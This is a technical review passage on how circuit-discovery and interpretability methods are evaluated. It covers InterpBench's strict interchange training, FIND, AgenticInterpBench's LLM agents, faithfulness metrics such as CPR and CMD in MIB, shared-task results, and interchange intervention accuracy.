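The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, which happens only when A and B are both true, so it is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose that $h_1$ should stand for A and $h_2$ for B. Take a base input where only B is true, which makes $h_2$ equal to 0.5, and replace $h_1$ with its value from a source input where only A is true, which is 0.45. The program now has both A and B true, so it answers "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it answers "false". Each internal number also carries a little information about the other input, and the network's answer depends on it. The network gets 26 of the 32 possible interchanges right, or 81.25%. A single training update on one such interchange raised this to 100%.

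### Why the training has to be strict

Interchange training intervenes only on components that have been assigned a variable, so the other components can do anything that doesn't disturb the result. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that should compute $3x + 2$, where only one of the three components belongs to the circuit.

Suppose that this component computes $3x + 2$, the second adds $x$ to the output, and the third subtracts $x$. The second and third cancel, so the output is always correct, as is the result of any interchange on the first component. But at $x = 1$, where the output should be 5, replacing the second component's activation with its value at $x = 5$ changes the output to 9. Patching would correctly show that the second component affects the output, but this finding would count as an error under the answer key.

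Gupta and colleagues therefore added a *strictness loss*. During training, they also intervene on components outside the circuit and penalise the network if its answer changes:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, U)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a component with no assigned variable and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. A third loss rewards correct answers when there is no intervention.

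In models trained without the extra loss, some components outside the circuit strongly affected the output. In the main models trained with it, replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit with its activation from another input almost never changed the answer, and did so at most 9% of the time.

When Gupta and colleagues instead set activations to zero, the median component outside the circuit in one model changed the answer 75% of the time. The strictness loss only requires that a component's contribution stay the same across inputs, so the component can still add a constant that the rest of the network depends on. They concede that their circuits may not be entirely true for this reason, but point out that many researchers already distrust patching with zeros. The circuit in these models is known with respect to interchange interventions, so the results of a method that intervenes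 in another way may justifiably differ from the key.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced everything outside the true circuit with average values at once, which is essentially the faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit. For the strictly trained version of `frac_prevs`, practically no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right fraction, and 84% stayed within 0.25. The models that sort inputs into categories did better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that so many replacements push the network into states it never normally enters, and they expect the same to happen in realistic models. If they are right, a correct circuit can get a poor faithfulness score.

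### What InterpBench contains and what it found

InterpBench is a set of 86 transformers trained this way. Gupta and colleagues wrote the programs for 26 of them with help from GPT-4 and took another 59 from TracrBench. The last model has a simplified IOI circuit, in which a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head pass information along. Most of the models have more attention heads than their program needs, so a search method has extra heads to rule out. MIB, a broader benchmark from 2025, has its own model with a known IOI circuit.

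The published evaluation covers 16 main models and the IOI model. The team trained the other 69 later, with a revised strictness loss that intervenes on many components outside the circuit at once. This makes the network less likely to develop backup components like those in GPT-2 small.

The strictly trained models are more realistic than Tracr's by two rough measures. The weights in the `frac_prevs` model are distributed much more like those of a normally trained transformer (a KL divergence of 0.16, against 6.87 for the Tracr version). Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured each model's accuracy without the components ACDC rejected. The strictly trained models' results had a correlation of 0.80 with those of normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's.

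The team then compared search methods on the 16 main models, scoring each by the area under the curve for edges, as Conmy and colleagues had done. They tested ACDC, subnetwork probing and *edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching each edge all at once instead of testing the edges one by one. A variant with *integrated gradients* averages several gradients for a better estimate. The last column below gives the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 50% would mean no difference.

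| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing, by edge | 0.028 | 54% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

ACDC clearly beats plain edge attribution patching and the original form of subnetwork probing. The result for subnetwork probing is new, since the hand-found circuits had left it unclear which of the two methods was better. ACDC's lead over the edge version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues conclude that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a test with 16 models could easily have missed a modest difference.

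The ranking may also partly reflect how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until they passed every interchange test. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, and ordinary language models might not have such small gradients. Integrated gradients seem to avoid the problem, so small gradients can't fully explain how gradient-based methods ranked.

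### What is still unrealistic

Each InterpBench model runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench models have too few features. Other researchers generate synthetic data to test them. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such easy models will not give faithful results on large ones.

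The circuits are also very small. Across 84 of the models, the average circuit has 1.94 components, and some have only one, whereas the IOI circuit, which was found by hand, has 26 heads. Many of the programs added from TracrBench apply a single operation to each number, such as doubling it or taking its square root, which one MLP can compute.

Individual components also matter much more in InterpBench's models than in GPT-2 small. In 11 of the 16 main models, replacing any one circuit component changed the answer almost every time. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small and found that replacing a head from the hand-found IOI circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average. They suggest that the real circuit is more spread out or has more redundancy. Components that everything depends on are the easiest to find in a circuit search, and InterpBench's circuits contain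 few others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that researchers are still concerned that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

More models would help with some of these problems, but strict training doesn't always succeed. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted to train a single predictor on the answer keys of many transformers, so that it could label the circuit in a new one. InterpBench had too few distinct cases for this, so they applied strict training to 30 more TracrBench programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed their check. Their predictor reached a median area under the curve of 0.946 on 16 cases it had not seen, and still reached 0.926 when they stopped it from passing information between connected parts of the transformer's graph. This may mean that the predictor learned some patterns specific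 to this family of models, which wouldn't help it with GPT-2 small. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models.

### Scoring the explanation

InterpBench tests whether a method identifies the components in a circuit. A researcher could correctly name the first MLP and the second-layer head in `frac_prevs` without knowing what either does. Explanations in words or code are harder to score, but they can also be checked against a known program.

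*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind. It has over 2,000 functions that imitate what parts of a network might compute. Some work on numbers, some edit strings, and some respond to a concept such as road transport. Many have a complication, such as random noise or an exception like "give the capital of the country, unless the country is in South America". The system under test can try any input and see the output, but it can't look inside the function. It then has to describe the function in English, and also in code if the function works on numbers or strings.

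Schwettmann and colleagues score the code by comparing its outputs with those of the real function. To score the English description, they give it to a language model along with three input-output examples, only one of which comes from the function, and ask the model to pick the one that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The two scores can differ widely for the same system. GPT-4 wrote exactly correct code for 23% of the string functions, while its English descriptions of those functions passed 82% of the time. The wrong examples usually come from very different functions, so a vague description is often enough to rule them out. GPT-4 also tended to try common words first and could miss a narrow concept. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it a few relevant examples to start from, its success on concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. Without such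 help, it failed to describe 48% of all functions adequately. These results are from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

FIND tests only part of what mechanistic interpretability needs, because a description of a function would be equally correct for two networks that compute it in different ways.

### Can language models explain a circuit?

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark that does let the system look inside the transformer. It uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. It leaves out IOI because a language model might simply remember what people have published about it.

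The agent being tested gets the transformer, the location of its circuit and five examples of inputs with outputs. It has to give each component one of five labels and a short description, and then say what task the whole circuit performs. The labels are:

- *indicator*, which detects a property of the current token
- *mapper*, which transforms each position's value separately
- *combiner*, which merges two or more signals
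- *aggregator*, which summarises several positions, for example by counting
- *router*, which moves content from one position to another

Khan and colleagues worked out the correct labels and descriptions by tracing each component back to the line of the program it implements. Two language models grade the agent's descriptions, and the lower grade counts. The grades agreed well with those of human judges.

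The team built an agent called HyVE to take the test. For each component, HyVE observes the activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs an experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in all. For the first MLP in `frac_prevs`, HyVE observed that the output for "x" was very different from the outputs for other tokens, which all looked alike. It hypothesized that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by swapping activations between "x" and other tokens. The model's output changed almost exactly as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

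The team ran HyVE with four language models:

| Language model | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that fit their observations, but had most of their trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested the hypothesis only partially.

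An agent can get most labels right from the component type alone. In this benchmark, attention heads are always aggregators or routers, and MLPs always have one of the other three labels. An agent that called every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would get 64% right without running the model, so Qwen's 67% is barely better than this baseline.

Identifying the task doesn't require looking inside the model either, because the examples often reveal it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task exactly as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the transformer. Of the three scores for the agent's answers, the description score best measures whether it understood the mechanism, and no model scored above 0.59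 on it.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The circuit has ten components, including some that seem to carry the answer but have little effect on the output. People judged that Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, because it often treated activations that correlated with the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that a model that describes InterpBench circuits well may not do as well on a circuit that developed through ordinary training.

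## How are circuits scored in ordinary language models?

Researchers usually score a circuit in an ordinary language model by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they replace everything outside the circuit. They can measure this without already knowing the correct circuit, which matters because an ordinary model doesn't come with a program that lists the circuit's parts. However, the score can change a great deal depending on how they do the replacement.

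### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how much it matters. Their word for a replacement that removes a component's contribution is *ablation*. Anyone who ablates part of a model has to choose:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or into neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one edge
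- what to put there instead: zeros, random noise, an average over many inputs, or the value from one other input
- whether to do this at every token or only at some of them
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

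Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had got 87% by replacing the outputs of heads with averages, except for each circuit head's output at the token positions where it performs its function. Replacing edges instead of whole outputs gave much higher scores. Using values from other sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ignoring token positions. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did, while others scored below 0%, meaning it favored "John". The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made the original team less confident and might have led it to a different circuit.

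A circuit's score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher number. Scores for individual sentences vary widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave differently from the model on many sentences.

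It is also hard to predict whether a choice will raise or lower the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components can make a circuit look too good, because the components can then use connections that the search never identified. For the IOI circuit, however, the stricter test on edges gave the higher score. Recent methods still have this problem. *CircuitKIT* reports an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that contains 371 of the model's 528 components. It scored a perfect 1.00 when the other components took their values from another input, and 0.35 when they were set to zero.

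Miller and colleagues used the Tracr networks to find the cause. One of these networks, like `frac_prevs`, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The answer key of Conmy and colleagues included an edge from the input straight to the attention head, which the head uses only to get the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. But setting the edge to zero removes the positions, and the head stops working.

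The answer key listed the edges that are necessary when all others are set to zero, but ACDC had replaced edge values with values from other inputs during its search. This mismatch explains ACDC's low scores of 0.679 and 0.200 on the two networks. When Miller and colleagues matched the key to the ablation and ran all three search methods on edges, every method recovered both circuits perfectly.

The choice of ablation partly defines the task. GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next, and which name. If a researcher sets the components outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to do both. If the researcher instead replaces their activations with averages over similar sentences, those averages contain the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick which one. The two circuits' scores aren't comparable, though neither circuit is more correct.

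### A shared set of choices

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, dealt with this by making most of the choices once, for everybody. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for circuits, and another for finding the place where a model stores a given concept. The circuit track uses four tasks:

- *IOI*, with 40,000 sentences.
- *Arithmetic*, with about 75,000 questions that ask for the sum or difference of two numbers of up to two digits.
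- *Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA)*, with 260 questions about the colour of an object. The question contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to find the right letter.
- *The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC)*, with 7,500 school science questions, also multiple choice, in an easy and a hard set.

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because interpretability researchers had studied them a lot, and the other two tasks because researchers had not studied them much. If researchers keep working on the same few tasks, their methods may come to suit only those tasks.

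The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Looking for the circuit behind a task makes little sense if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI sentences right but only 6% of the MCQA questions, so it is scored only on IOI. Circuits are scored for 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately.

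Every question comes with fixed *counterfactual inputs*, which supply the replacement values. For MCQA, for example, the letters or the order of the answers change so that a different letter is right. Mueller and colleagues fixed these inputs because, as Miller and colleagues had argued, two teams test different abilities if one swaps the two names in an IOI sentence and the other puts in a random name.

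Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload their circuits, or a score for every component, to a server that tests them on hidden questions. The hidden IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. MIB therefore has unseen test data and automatic scoring, which the ACDC evaluation lacked. The server measures only how a submitted circuit behaves, since it has no correct circuit to compare it with.

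### Faithfulness as a formula

MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the right answer for the counterfactual input. Its value is $m(N)$ for the full model and $m(C)$ when everything outside the circuit $C$ takes counterfactual values. In the empty circuit $\varnothing$, every component takes its counterfactual value.

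For example, in the sentence about John, Mary and the bag that contains "John gave", GPT-2 small's logit difference is +3.34 in favour of "Mary". With the empty circuit, where every component takes its value from the "Mary gave" sentence, the difference is −3.20. A circuit that reached +2.00 would have a faithfulness of (2.00 + 3.20) / (3.34 + 3.20), or about 0.80. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the empty circuit's value, so the same circuit would score 2.00 / 3.34, or about 0.60.

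Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task well, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. For example, the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower its performance on the IOI task, so they belong only in the second kind of circuit.

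MIB therefore has two scores. Both of them cover circuits of many sizes, so that a method can't gain from a lucky choice of size:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit a method returns when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's edges. (Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.) MIB measures faithfulness, $f$, at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines to form a curve. *CPR*, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under this curve, and higher is better. *CMD*, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

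Here is an invented example with fewer sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ for method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| $f$ for method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area between two neighbouring sizes is the gap between them times the average height of the curve. For CPR this gives:

- Method A: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.09
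- Method B: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.93

For CMD, the heights are the distances from 1. These are 1, 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0 for method A, and 1, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 for method B:

- Method A: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.23
- Method B: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.07

Method A scores better on CPR and method B scores better on CMD, although they differ only in the circuit with half the edges. At that size, method A's circuit favors the right answer 1.4 times as strongly as the full model does, perhaps because it lacks some components that weaken this preference in the full model. The stronger preference raises method A's CPR but worsens its CMD.

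The example also shows that small circuits contribute little to CPR. Circuits with up to a fifth of the edges add only 0.13 to either method's score, although a circuit with a fifth of the edges would already be far too big for a person to read. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of two flaws in CPR. Even a random ranking of the components gets about 0.25, because $f$ has to climb from 0 to 1 between half the model and all of it. The other flaw is that $f$ has no upper limit, so a value far above 1 at one size can make up for failures at other sizes.

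### How the methods search

Most of the methods first give every edge or component a score, and then build circuits from the highest-scoring ones.

*Exact edge patching* measures each edge's score directly. The researcher replaces one edge's value with its counterfactual value, runs the model, records the change in $m$, and restores the edge before testing the next. (ACDC is similar, but it deletes edges as it goes, so later tests depend on earlier ones.) GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so exact patching takes about 32,000 runs per sentence. MIB reports results for this method only on its two smallest language models.

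Testing components one at a time can mislead when a model has backups. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show this with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. When they patched the name movers, the effect on the output was only 0.14, because the backup name movers compensated. The backups had an effect of 0.74, so a ranking by effect would put them above the name movers, which the model normally relies on. The team then repeated the experiment while holding later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate. The name movers then had an effect of 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

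*Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the edges at once. If an edge carries the activation $h$, and $h'$ is its counterfactual value, then

$$\text{change in } m \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

The gradient $\partial m / \partial h$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation $h$ changes. One backward pass through the model, as in training, provides the gradients for every edge. The estimate is exact if $m$ is linear in $h$, but often it isn't. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with $h$ until $h$ reaches 1 and is constant after that, and patching would change $h$ from 3 to 0. The real change in $m$ is −1, but the gradient at $h = 3$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no change.

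*Integrated gradients* correct for this by averaging the gradient over several points on the way from $h$ to $h'$. In this example the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and −3 × 1/3 gives the right answer of −1. MIB includes two versions. *EAP-IG-inputs* blends the token vectors of the two inputs in different proportions and lets the model compute everything else from each blend. *EAP-IG-activations* blends activations inside the model. (EAP stands for edge attribution patching.)

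A *learned mask* assigns each edge a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs on the mixture $\alpha h + (1 - \alpha) h'$. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's answer, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards 0. This can find edges that matter only in combination. But the penalty's strength determines the circuit's size, so a researcher who wants circuits of ten sizes may have to train ten masks. The training can also be unstable. Subnetwork probing, one of the early alternatives to ACDC, uses learned masks.

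### What MIB found

Mueller and colleagues report that attribution patching with integrated gradients beats plain attribution patching and most other methods, and that a learned mask called UGS also does well. They also report that circuits made of edges beat circuits made of whole components, and that counterfactual values work better as replacements than averages or other values.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on the hidden test data. The table below shows some of them for the task researchers know best and for the hardest one. The last column covers a different kind of model, a transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, using the approach of InterpBench. Because they knew the circuit, they could compare the edges a method found with the correct ones, measured by the area under the curve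 (AUC), as in the ACDC evaluation.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small on IOI | CPR, Llama on hard ARC | CMD, GPT-2 small on IOI | CMD, Llama on hard ARC | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | – | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
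| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG-inputs is the best all-round method among these. It has a higher CPR than plain attribution patching (with counterfactual values) for every model and task, and a higher CPR than exact edge patching on both of Qwen's tasks, though not on GPT-2 small. On CMD, it matches or beats plain attribution patching on IOI and arithmetic, but plain attribution patching does as well or better on Llama's multiple-choice tasks.

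The advantage of edges over whole components has exceptions too. On IOI, plain attribution patching on whole components has a CPR between 0.26 and 0.30, hardly more than a random ranking. But on MCQA with Llama, the same method reaches 1.69, while no edge version in the original benchmark gets above 1.05.

Some CPR values are strange. EAP-IG-inputs gets 3.20 for Gemma-2 on IOI, so averaged over all sizes, its circuits favor the right name more than three times as strongly as Gemma does. The circuits may do IOI well, but they are a very inaccurate description of what Gemma does.

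### The model with a known circuit

The methods rank differently on the known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs scores below plain EAP, and EAP-IG-activations scores best in the table. Patching with averages is slightly better at finding the correct edges than patching with counterfactual values, although its CMD on GPT-2 small is ten times worse.

The check shows that one method can do better than another on faithfulness but worse at finding a known circuit. It can't establish which method to trust on Llama, because it covers one small model that runs one algorithm, and the model's circuit came from a special kind of training that may suit some methods more than others. The numbers are also noisy. Random scores should average 0.5 but averaged 0.44 over three attempts, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.81 may not mean much.

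### Gains from the 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Entrants in the circuit track submitted eight methods, most of which built on the attribution methods above.

*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods in three ways. The parallel version averages each edge's scores from plain attribution patching and the two versions with integrated gradients. The sequential version uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs to start edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. The hybrid averages the three attribution scores with the result of the sequential version.

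In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the existing edge scores but changed how edges are selected from them. Because an edge can help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They also tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges and filling the rest with the edges that had the largest effects, helpful or harmful. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds edges one at a time, with integer programming, which looks for the best set as a whole.

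A third entry, by Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. These are the results for the three combinations that the ensemble team entered:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small on IOI | CPR, Qwen on IOI | CPR, Qwen on MCQA | CMD, GPT-2 small on IOI | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CMD, Qwen on MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
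| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR in all three cases, though on GPT-2 small it is only slightly ahead of exact edge patching. Edge selection has the best CMD on IOI, but the baseline was already so close to zero that it could hardly improve. In one case, Llama on MCQA, edge selection has a CMD of 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching. Path scoring does well on GPT-2 small but is close to random on Qwen.

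Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. The entrants knew this, so Nikankin and colleagues used one recipe for CMD and another for CPR. For CPR, they did not fix the share of helpful edges and relied on the resampling to keep only edges that help consistently. This is sensible in a contest with two scores, but it gives the team two different circuits for the same model and task. The competition also did not compare running times, and averaging four methods takes more computation than running one.

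### Results from 2026

Other researchers have since used MIB to test new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients backward through certain parts of a transformer. Compared with the results in the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD for Llama on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients.

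The biggest improvement in scores came in September 2026 from Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a mask without a penalty. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$ and shifts all the components' scores by the same amount until the mask values add up to $k$. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, one training run yields a ranking that works for every circuit size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. The method took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

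A CPR of 5.6 is only possible if the circuits greatly overshoot the full model. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used MIB's public test data to test the circuits that Arora's team had released. They reported that 1 − CMD summed to 1.0 over the 12 combinations, which gives an average CMD of about 0.92. Circuits chosen with random scores have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the hidden data. By this measure, the circuits from the leaderboard's best method resemble the full model less than random ones do, though the comparison is rough because the random circuits consist of edges and the released ones of whole components.

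Circuits that overshoot can still be good. Arora and colleagues also used *compactness*, a measure that overshoot doesn't affect. It counts how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and it gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka Attribution beat integrated gradients on compactness or came close, depending on how finely the team divided the model. The method finds small sets of components that can do the task, though with far more confidence than the full model.

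Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of components together and learns which sets do the most damage. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. Its 1 − CMD scores sum to 9.1, an average CMD of about 0.24, while Matryoshka Attribution still leads on CPR. Holding later components fixed placed the name movers correctly but was less useful in general. Holding all later components fixed lowered JuntaLearner's scores on GPT-2 small and Llama.

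CMD has the same bias towards large circuits as CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-1.7B, where one ranking recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits upwards, while another recovers nothing until the circuit has about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second ranking scores higher on both metrics, with a CPR of 1.01 against 0.94 and a 1 − CMD of 0.95 against 0.94. Their own summary score ignores anything above 1 and weights circuit sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as going from 25% to 50%. The first ranking scores higher on this summary, at 0.76 against 0.59.

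They also argue that faithfulness covers only half of the question. It measures what a circuit can do alone, and not whether the model depends on it. So they added a score for how much performance drops when they patch the circuit itself, and another that subtracts the damage to other tasks, since patching a head that everything relies on would ruin IOI too. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, their summaries look like this:

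| Method | Faithfulness | Damage when patched | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of heads, ranked by signed effect | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of heads, ranked by size of effect | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed effect | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

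Exact patching scores almost the same as the new method, JuntaLearner, here, provided that heads with negative effects are ranked last. Its main drawback is speed. On Llama, the slowest task took 97 minutes with exact patching and about 15 with JuntaLearner.

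## How is it tested whether a feature stands for a given concept?

A circuit score shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what those parts represent. Two researchers could agree that a head belongs in the IOI circuit and still disagree about whether it carries the repeated name or only that name's position in the sentence. MIB's second track tests claims about what a part represents. An entrant says that part of an activation stands for a concept. The benchmark then changes that part and checks whether the model behaves as if the concept had changed.

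### Causal abstraction

The theory behind the test is *causal abstraction*. A researcher writes a small program, the *causal model*, that might describe how the network does a task. The researcher then tests whether changing one variable in the program has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

For the addition of two-digit numbers, Mueller and colleagues use the method children learn at school. Add the ones digits and keep the last digit of the sum. If the sum is 10 or more, carry a 1. Then add the tens digits and the carry. The variable of interest is the carry, which is 0 or 1. Their example has 17 + 75 as the base input and 11 + 71 as the counterfactual:

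| | Sum of ones digits | Carry | Tens digits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 17 + 75 | 12 | 1 | 1 and 7 | 92 |
| Counterfactual, 11 + 71 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 7 | 82 |
| Base with the counterfactual's carry | 12 | 0 | 1 and 7 | 82 |

The last row is the causal model's prediction. To test it on Llama, the researcher takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry in the run on 11 + 71 and copies it into the run on 17 + 75. If Llama now answers 82, the claim passes for this pair of inputs. Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models with the same pair of interchange interventions, one in the program and one in the network.

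*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree. With $H$ for the causal model, $X$ for its variable, $N$ for the network, $\Pi$ for the part of the activation matched to $X$, and $D$ for the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\big[\,H_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

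The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. MIB uses only pairs where the network answers both inputs correctly without any intervention.

The choice of pairs matters. In the example above, 82 is also the counterfactual's own answer, so a researcher who copied over the entire activation could pass without finding the carry. (Mueller and colleagues describe this pair as leaving the carry unchanged, which must be an error, since it goes from 1 to 0.) The other half of MIB's addition pairs are random and can expose this mistake. The preprint of the MIB paper pairs 17 + 25 with 30 + 47. Removing the carry should change 42 to 32, whereas copying the entire activation would give 77.

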